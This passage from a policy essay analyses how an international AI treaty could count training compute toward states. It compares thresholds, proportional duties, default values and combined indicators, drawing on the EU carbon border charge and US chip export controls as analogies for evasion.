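There are early signs of such sorting in India, whose steel is among the most carbon-intensive that Europe imports. In *Early signs that the EU carbon border adjustment mechanism is reshaping EU–India steel trade*, Vriz, Cojoianu and colleagues (2026) matched shipment records with independent estimates of each company's emissions. During the reporting phase, companies with high emissions sharply reduced their exports to the EU, while companies with low emissions maintained theirs. Vriz and colleagues see this as the effect the EU intended. But it would reduce emissions only if the dirtier companies produced less or became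 cleaner, and they may have sold the steel elsewhere. Eurometal's *CBAM shifts focus to verification for Indian steel* reports that leading Indian steelmakers are also matching shipments for Europe with their cleaner production routes, so the same sorting is happening within companies.

The EU is trying to close these gaps. On 1 December 2026 its member states and Parliament reached a deal, which they still have to adopt formally. SteelOrbis' *EU Council and Parliament reach agreement on CBAM extension* reports that the deal includes measures against shuffling and extends the charge to 417 more products from 2028. Most of these are made largely of steel or aluminium, and companies could otherwise avoid the charge by having the metal lightly processed into such products before importing it.

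A treaty that controlled the sale of models would face similar problems. A developer could sell an app built on an unapproved model instead of the model itself. X could also shuffle by selling a fully inspected model in treaty states and training a more capable one in B for customers elsewhere. Regulators in A would find nothing wrong with the model on sale there, but somebody abroad could still use the more capable model to attack A.

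### The AI Diffusion Rule

The United States briefly used both territory and headquarters as criteria in its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which controlled exports of advanced chips. The rule put few limits on 18 allies and almost completely shut out countries under American arms embargoes, including China. Most other countries had a quota of roughly 50,000 H100s each for 2025 to 2027.

The rule's treatment of a company also depended on where the company was based. Cloud companies from the United States or an allied country could apply for permission to build data centres in quota countries without using up the quota. They had to keep at least 75% of their AI computing power in the United States and allied countries, and could put no more than 7% in any other single country. American companies also had to keep half of theirs in the United States. Subsidiaries were treated according to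 where their ultimate parent had its headquarters, so a Chinese company could not get around the rule through a subsidiary in Malaysia.

These limits would not have stopped X from moving its run. With a quota of 50,000 H100s, B could still have hosted the run, which would have taken about 26 weeks instead of 21. If X had permission to build abroad and owned a million H100s, its 7% allowance would have been 70,000, more than the 63,000 it needs. A run ten times larger would have exceeded both limits.

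Nobody knows how companies would have responded, because the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would withdraw the rule, days before the main requirements were due to apply. One of its objections was that the rule offended dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. A treaty would also divide states into tiers, but it should cause less offence because it would sort them by their own measured activity rather than by how much the US government trusts them.

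### Certifying states instead of counting their runs

Another approach avoids attribution almost entirely. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an international organisation that would set minimum safety standards. It would certify states, rather than individual companies or models, if their regulation met those standards. Member states would ban imports of goods whose supply chains included AI from uncertified states, and could also stop exporting AI chips to those states. The proposal draws on aviation, shipping and banking, where international bodies already assess how well states supervise their own industries.

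X would gain little by moving its training run to B if B were uncertified, because X could not sell the model in A, and B would struggle to buy chips. If B were certified, X could train there, but only under rules that met the minimum standard. Nobody would need to calculate how many FLOP belonged to each state.

The trade ban would be hard to enforce. Nearly any product might involve AI at some stage, from its design to its advertising, and customs officers can't tell which model an engineer used. The EU had to extend its charge to 417 more products just to keep track of steel and aluminium. The ban would also be hardest to use against the states that matter most. Members could cut off a small host state with little disruption, but refusing to certify the United States or China would disrupt much of world trade. The proposal also covers only civilian AI, so it wouldn't apply to a military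 training run.

### Rules that reach into other states

The developer rule makes A responsible for what X does in B, so A needs information about chips on B's territory. Governments have long accepted a similar approach in competition law. Lancieri and colleagues describe how American and European authorities came to prosecute any cartel that raised prices at home, wherever its members made their agreement.

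But Lancieri and colleagues say that such laws remain the exception. If several large countries apply their rules abroad, companies face conflicting obligations that they can't escape by moving. Lancieri and colleagues doubt that the United States or the EU could impose its AI rules on everyone else, and expect fragmentation with occasional cooperation. Border charges also cause resentment. In the models that Branger and Quirion reviewed, the charges shift part of the cost of climate policy to countries that never agreed to it.

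A treaty answers this objection for its members, because B would have agreed to the rule when it joined. If B did not join, it could forbid its data centres from giving records to A's inspectors. A would then have to get the records from X, which is under A's jurisdiction and knows how much compute it rented.

### Charging two states for the same run

The treaty could count X's run towards both the state where X is based and the state where the chips are, but this would count the run twice. Giving each state half would avoid that, but it works badly with a threshold. The table shows what happens when X trains in B, again in units of 10^26 FLOP.

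| Rule | A's total | B's total | States with heavy duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| All to the host state | 1 | 4.5 | B |
| Half to each | 3 | 2.5 | none |
| All to both | 5 | 4.5 | A and B |

Counting half the run towards each state avoids double counting but lets both states escape their duties, just as if X had split the run between two data centres. If the full run counts towards both states' totals, A gains nothing from the move and B has to accept heavy duties to host the run. X could then no longer free A from its duties by moving only its headquarters or only its chips.

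With full counting, the three totals add up to 10.3×10^26 FLOP, although only 6.3×10^26 were performed. The overcount matters if the treaty divides a fixed cost among its members or sets duties by each state's share of the world total. It doesn't matter for a fixed threshold, because the treaty body only has to compare each state's total with 3.5×10^26 FLOP. The treaty body could keep a separate world total that counts each run once.

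Counting an activity towards two states' totals could still be unfair or wasteful if X had to go through every inspection twice. The EU avoids charging twice for the same carbon by subtracting what a producer has already paid abroad. SteelOrbis' *EU sets rules for deducting third-country carbon costs under CBAM* reports that the EU recognises systems including Turkey's, China's and India's, and that the deduction covers only what the producer actually paid, after free allowances and refunds. Inspections are harder to subtract than money, but A could accept a report from B's inspectors if they had done the same checks to the same standard.

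B might still object that it merely rents out buildings and electricity. A country like Malaysia could end up with heavy duties because of models it doesn't develop and can't control. It would make more sense to give each state the duties it can carry out. B can count the chips and let inspectors into the data centre, while A can require X to test the model and refuse it a licence. B's duties would then be heavier than if it hosted nothing but lighter than A's.

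If X moved both its headquarters and its run to a state outside the treaty, neither count would include the run in a member's total. The members would have to rely on chip export controls and on barring X from selling its model to their people.

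## Thresholds, default values and combined metrics

Whichever state a run counts towards, the treaty still has to turn each state's total training compute into duties. The three-state example uses a single threshold of 3.5×10^26 FLOP, so state A can escape all its heavy duties by shedding 1.5×10^26 FLOP, or 30% of its total. If duties grew in proportion to training compute, shedding the same amount would relieve A of only 30% of them.

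Suppose A's duties cost $500 million a year at its current total (an invented figure). Under the threshold, A saves nothing by shedding 1.4×10^26 FLOP but saves the whole $500 million by shedding slightly more. If duties were proportional instead, A would save $100 million for every 10^26 FLOP it shed.

Proportional duties also add up to the same total when X moves its run to another member state or splits it between them. If each 10^26 FLOP carries one unit of duties, the three states have 6.3 units between them wherever X trains, because B takes on whatever A loses. X would gain only if B enforced its duties less strictly or stayed outside the treaty.

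A proportional schedule rewards every state for each FLOP it cuts or hides, so the treaty body has to measure every state's compute accurately. A threshold, by contrast, gives states far from it no reason to cut or hide compute. A treaty can scale payments and inspection days, but not a licensing requirement, which either applies to a developer or doesn't.

Tradable permits are one way to make costs proportional. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) proposes them mainly to make AI more efficient, not safer. One method it describes, grandfathering, gives each company free permits for a fixed share of its past activity. If a treaty gave states free permits for 80% of their past compute, A would get permits for 4×10^26 FLOP and have to buy the rest. A state that knew the baseline year in advance could train more in that year to get more permits. A state with enough money could also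 buy permits for even the most dangerous training run.

### The case for thresholds

A threshold is simple and exempts small actors. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* points out that frontier training costs millions of dollars, so a compute threshold leaves out small companies, universities and individual researchers. The effect would be even larger among states, since most have no frontier training to report.

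Heim and Koessler also argue that compute thresholds are fairly hard to circumvent, because a developer that uses less compute generally gets a less capable model. If X stays under a limit on individual runs by training a smaller model, the limit has worked. This argument doesn't apply to national totals, because A's total can fall without any model getting smaller.

A sharp threshold would make more sense if danger rose sharply. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* gives the example of early versions of GPT-3, whose performance at arithmetic was close to zero until training reached about 2×10^22 FLOP and then improved suddenly. Some researchers think such jumps come from the way tests score answers. Even if the jumps are real, different abilities appear at different amounts of compute, and they depend on the size of one model, not on a country's total compute.

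A treaty could keep most of the simplicity of a single threshold by exempting each state's first 10^26 FLOP and setting duties in proportion to the rest. A would then have 4 units of duties, and B and C would have none. If X moved 1.5×10^26 FLOP to B, A would have 2.5 units and B would have 1. The move would reduce total duties by an eighth, whereas under the single threshold it removes all the heavy duties.

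### Nvidia's chips for China

American export controls provide the clearest evidence of how a company responds to a sharp limit. In October 2022 BIS, the agency that administers them, began to require a licence to sell a chip to China if the chip reached limits on both computing performance and the speed at which it exchanges data with other chips. Nvidia's A100 reached both.

A month later Nvidia had a version of the A100 for China, the A800. Euronews (2022) reported that it exchanged data at 400 gigabytes per second, down from the A100's 600, the rate at which the rule began to apply. According to HotHardware's *NVIDIA's A800 Data Center GPU Sidesteps US Ban On Chip Exports*, the other main specifications were virtually unchanged. The rule covered only chips that reached both limits, so Nvidia had to lower just one figure.

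Nvidia did the same with the H100, and Chinese companies could buy the resulting H800 for nearly seven months, as Institute for Progress' *The H20 Problem* notes. DeepSeek says it trained V3 on H800s.

In October 2023, BIS dropped the limit on data exchange and covered chips that exceeded either of two other limits. One was on total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The other was on performance density, which is total processing performance divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. BIS says in *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* that the density limit was "designed to preempt future workarounds". The law firm Baker McKenzie explains that the workaround was to replace one restricted chip with several smaller ones, much as a developer might split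 a training run.

About three weeks later, *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2023) reported that Nvidia had designed three more chips for China. The table compares the most powerful of them, the H20, with the limits that Export Compliance Daily lists and the figures in Wccftech's *NVIDIA Preps More Hopper AI GPUs for Chinese Market*.

| Rule | Lowest relevant limit | Restricted chip | Chip for China |
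|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022, data exchange | 600 GB per second | A100: 600 | A800: 400 |
| October 2023, performance | 2,400 | H100: about 15,800 | H20: about 2,370 |
| October 2023, density | 3.2 | H100: 19.4 | H20: 2.9 |

The H20 was just over 1% below the performance limit. (The density limit of 3.2 applied to chips with a performance of at least 1,600.) But it calculated at less than a sixth of the H100's speed, so the rule did reduce what Chinese developers could buy for training. Patel and colleagues found, however, that one of the new chips was over 20% faster than the H100 at running language models. Generating text depends heavily on how fast a chip can read its memory, which the rule didn't measure.

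BIS had expected companies to design chips close to the limits. Exporters of data-centre chips in a band just below its strictest limits had to notify BIS and wait 25 days, and could then ship if no agency objected. The H20 was below even this band. A treaty could have a similar band, for example by requiring extra records from states with totals between 2.8×10^26 and 3.5×10^26 FLOP. X could avoid it by dividing its run so that A and B each had 2.75×10^26 FLOP.

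Rhodium Group's *All In* (2023) interpreted the new rule as a warning to chip designers that "the rules will catch up". Fortune (2023) reported that in December 2023 Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said of any chip redesigned around a limit, "I'm going to control it the very next day". Yet Nvidia's H20 chips were still on sale in China after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. A letter on the Senate Banking Committee's website says that the Commerce Department later resumed H20 exports after lobbying by Nvidia.

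In January 2026, BIS opened case-by-case review to much faster chips, with a performance of up to 21,000. Compute Law Blog's *Export control compliance for running advanced AI chips*, a weak source, reports that the new limits include memory speed. If so, BIS now measures memory speed, which it had missed in the H20, but the H20 is well within the new limit.

Tom's Hardware's *US govt warns that sanctions swerving GPUs will fall under their control* reports that Raimondo also wanted to tell companies what the controls were meant to prevent, instead of relying only on fixed limits. This approach makes designing to a limit riskier. It works when one government makes the rules, but treaty members would have to trust somebody to decide when a lawful arrangement defeated the treaty's purpose.

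The Nvidia case concerns a company's products, not national totals. Still, X could react faster than Nvidia did, because dividing a run between data centres doesn't require designing anything.

### Default values

The treaty body has to assign a figure to any state that declares nothing. Suppose five states have true totals of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5×10^26 FLOP, and the treaty body assigns every silent state the average, 3×10^26. The two lowest states will prove their figures, because these are below the average. The average of the remaining states is then 4×10^26, so the third state proves its figure too, and the fourth follows. Only the highest state stays silent, which reveals that its total is the highest. Economists call this process unravelling.

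Assigning the worst plausible value from the start, here 5×10^26, makes it happen at once. The EU's border charge uses a milder version by adding mark-ups to its default values.

For a real state, the treaty body could start with the number of chips that manufacturers have shipped there. If C had 25,000 H100s, they could perform about 3.9×10^26 FLOP in a year at half their rated speed. This total would become C's default, and C would have heavy duties unless it proved that its chips had done other work. A state with 500 H100s would have a default of only about 0.08×10^26 FLOP, so it could ignore the procedure.

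Unravelling only works if the treaty body can check declarations. Otherwise, every state can declare a low figure and the default never applies. Strict defaults therefore require independent evidence about data centres and chips.

Providing proof must also be less burdensome for a state than the duties it would avoid. C may have chips in military data centres, or its cloud companies may have promised customers secrecy. If C prefers heavy duties to opening those records, its failure to provide proof is weak evidence of what it is training. The treaty body would then be inspecting a low-risk state.

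A government also has to know its own figure before it can report it in place of a default. The OECD found that most of the organisations it surveyed didn't measure their AI compute, so their governments might accept a high default because they lack records rather than because they have something to hide.

A sharp threshold makes disclosure less complete. C has to account for only about a tenth of its chips' time to get from 3.9×10^26 down to 3.5×10^26 FLOP, and has no reason to document the rest. A state with a true total of 4×10^26 and a default of 5×10^26 has no reason to document any, because its duties are heavy either way. If duties were proportional, both states would benefit from every additional hour of chip time they documented.

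Defaults also don't bind states outside the treaty. A member facing a very high default might leave, particularly if it thinks its rivals control the treaty body.

### Combining several indicators

A state can lower one indicator much more easily than several, so the treaty could combine training compute, chip stock, measured capability and spending. Suppose each score is a percentage of the indicator's threshold, so a score above 100 is too high. Compute and chips count toward the state where the chips are located, while capability and spending count toward the state where the developer is based. A state's capability score is that of its best model. The compute scores come from the example, and the rest are invented.

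| State | Compute | Chips | Capability | Spending | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, X trains in A | 143 | 110 | 130 | 117 | 125 | 143 |
| A, X trains in B | 29 | 110 | 130 | 117 | 96 | 130 |
| B, X trains in A | 14 | 110 | 20 | 16 | 40 | 110 |
| B, X trains in B | 129 | 110 | 20 | 16 | 69 | 129 |
| C | 23 | 50 | 70 | 37 | 45 | 70 |
| C, after Y distils X's model | 29 | 50 | 120 | 37 | 59 | 120 |

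With an average, one low score offsets the others. When X moves its run to B, A's average falls to 96 and A has light duties, although three of its four scores are still above 100. C also keeps its light duties after distilling X's model. Unequal weights could change these results, but states would bargain for weights that suited them. A geometric average, which multiplies the scores and takes the fourth root, would be even worse here because it gives low scores more influence, and A's score would drop to about 83.

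If duties depend on the highest score, A has to bring all four scores below 100 to escape heavy duties. C also gets heavy duties once it has a dangerous model. The American chip rules changed in a similar way. In 2022 they applied to a chip only if it reached both limits, but in 2023 exceeding either was enough.

The drawback is that B has heavy duties even when X trains in A. B has many chips but uses them mostly to answer users' questions, and its developers have no dangerous models. Each additional indicator is another chance to wrongly put a low-risk state like B over a threshold. If each indicator did this to 5% of low-risk states, and the errors were independent, using the highest of four indicators would wrongly flag about 19% of these states. Out of 190 low-risk states, that is about 35, compared with 9 or 10 for a single indicator. Real errors would probably overlap, since rich countries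 tend to have both more chips and more spending, so 35 is an upper estimate for that error rate.

Requiring any two scores above 100 would catch only about three of the 190. It would also classify A and B correctly in every row, but it would miss C after distillation, because only C's capability score is high.

A better rule would impose heavy duties if the capability score is above 100 or if at least two of the other three scores are. This rule gives sensible results in all six rows, but it was chosen to fit those invented rows and needs testing on real data. It also follows Heim and Koessler in pairing compute with capability tests.

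### Averages and reviews

A national total can change a lot from one year to the next, so a treaty might use an average over several years. This would protect B if it hosted one unusual run, because totals of 0.5, 0.5 and 4.5×10^26 FLOP average only 1.8×10^26. It would also keep A under its heavy duties for another year after its total fell, because totals of 5, 5 and 1×10^26 average about 3.7×10^26.

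But averages can make it easier to avoid heavy duties by alternating between states. If X trains in A one year and in B the next, A's two-year average is always 3×10^26 and B's is always 2.5×10^26, so neither ever has heavy duties. With annual totals, at least one always does.

Using the highest annual total from the past three years would work better. A and B would both have heavy duties once each had hosted X's run, and X would need four host states to keep avoiding them. But a state that honestly reduced its training would also have to wait three years for lighter duties. A gentler version could resemble an Ohio electricity tariff that Faivre and Cen describe. Under that tariff, large data centres pay for at least 85% of their contracted capacity, even if they use less. If A's counted total could fall by no more than 15% a year, it would take three years to fall from 5×10^26 to below 3.5×10^26.

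The treaty should also count over any twelve consecutive months instead of calendar years. Otherwise X could start its 21-week run in October and split it between two years without leaving A.

The threshold also needs regular review. According to Heim and Koessler, better algorithms are a reason to lower compute thresholds, while evidence that the covered models are fairly harmless is a reason to raise them. Cheaper computing also brings smaller developers over a fixed threshold, which makes oversight more expensive.

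According to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, the compute used for leading models grew four- to fivefold each year from 2010 to May 2024. If C's total grew fourfold each year, C would pass 3.5×10^26 FLOP in about 13 months. Lowering the threshold to keep pace with better algorithms would make C cross it sooner. That may be right, since C's models would be getting more dangerous, but if most states with AI developers end up in the heavy tier, the metric would no longer distinguish much between them.

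Harned explains in *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* that the EU's AI Act requires the European Commission to update its compute threshold when necessary. A treaty could give a technical body the same power, so updates wouldn't have to wait for every member to ratify an amendment. A review every few years would be far too slow, since Nvidia responded to each export rule within weeks and BIS then took a year to respond to Nvidia.

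### Selective submission to capability tests

If capability alone can put a state in the heavy tier, developers have a strong reason to game the tests. They can do so without training a model to fail, by testing several versions and submitting the one that scores lowest. Suppose X has ten equally capable versions of a model, each with a true score of 102, and chance moves a typical result by about 5 points. If X tests them all privately, the lowest result will be about 94 on average, so X could submit a genuine model with a genuine test result below 100. The treaty body should therefore run the tests itself, choose the versions at random and count the highest score.

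Testing only the best single model may also miss what several models can do together. Harned describes an experiment in which six openly available models, combined, beat GPT-4o, a leading OpenAI model at the time, on a test of answer quality. Each of the six was trained with less than 10^26 FLOP. A developer could likewise submit models separately and use them together.

Caputo points out that developers increasingly improve results by letting models reason for longer before they answer. A test that allows only short answers would therefore understate what the same model can do with more computing time. Testers would need to give the model the tools and computing time that a well-funded user could.

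Tests also can't measure a model that the developer never submits. To help with this, the treaty could require developers to register every large run, and could assign any unsubmitted model a default value equal to the highest capability plausible for its compute. This would work poorly for distilled models, which may be far more capable than expected for their compute.

### Designs compared

The table rates how well each design resists the four ways of avoiding duties when A, B and C are all members, using the same invented scores as above. "Strong" means that avoidance brings little benefit, though it may still be possible.

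| Design | Moving a run | Splitting a run | Distilling a foreign model | Understating figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold on FLOP, counted where the chips are | Weak: moving 1.5×10^26 frees A | Weak: both halves stay below the threshold | Weak: omits the teacher's training | Weak: hiding 1.5×10^26 removes all heavy duties |
| Duties proportional to the same FLOP | Fair: B takes on A's duties but may enforce them less | Strong: the parts carry the same duties as the whole | Weak: omits the teacher's training | Fair: hiding 1.5×10^26 saves only 30%, but every state gains by hiding some |
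| Threshold on FLOP, counted in full towards both host and developer's state | Strong: the run stays in A's total | Strong: A's total includes both halves | Weak: omits the teacher's training | Fair: two governments hold records to compare |
| Threshold on chip stock | Fair: A's score falls only if chips leave too | Fair: same reason | Weak: distillation needs few extra chips | Fair: inspectors can count declared chips but may miss hidden ones |
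| Threshold on the best model's capability | Strong: location doesn't affect the score | Strong: the finished model is the same | Strong: tests measure what the student learned | Fair: repeat tests expose false scores but not withheld models |
| Average of four scores | Weak: A falls to 96 | Fair: A stays above 100 unless nearly the whole run leaves | Weak: C reaches only 59 | Weak: one false compute figure can free A |
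| Highest of four scores | Strong: capability keeps A at 130 | Strong: same reason | Strong: C reaches 120 | Strong: A must falsify all four figures |
| Capability, or any two of the other scores | Strong: A's capability is enough | Strong: same reason | Strong: C's capability is enough | Strong: A must falsify three figures |
| Worst-value defaults, added to any design | No effect: A's figure is true | No effect: both figures are true | Weak: Y can document its compute honestly | Strong if states can prove their figures, otherwise weak |
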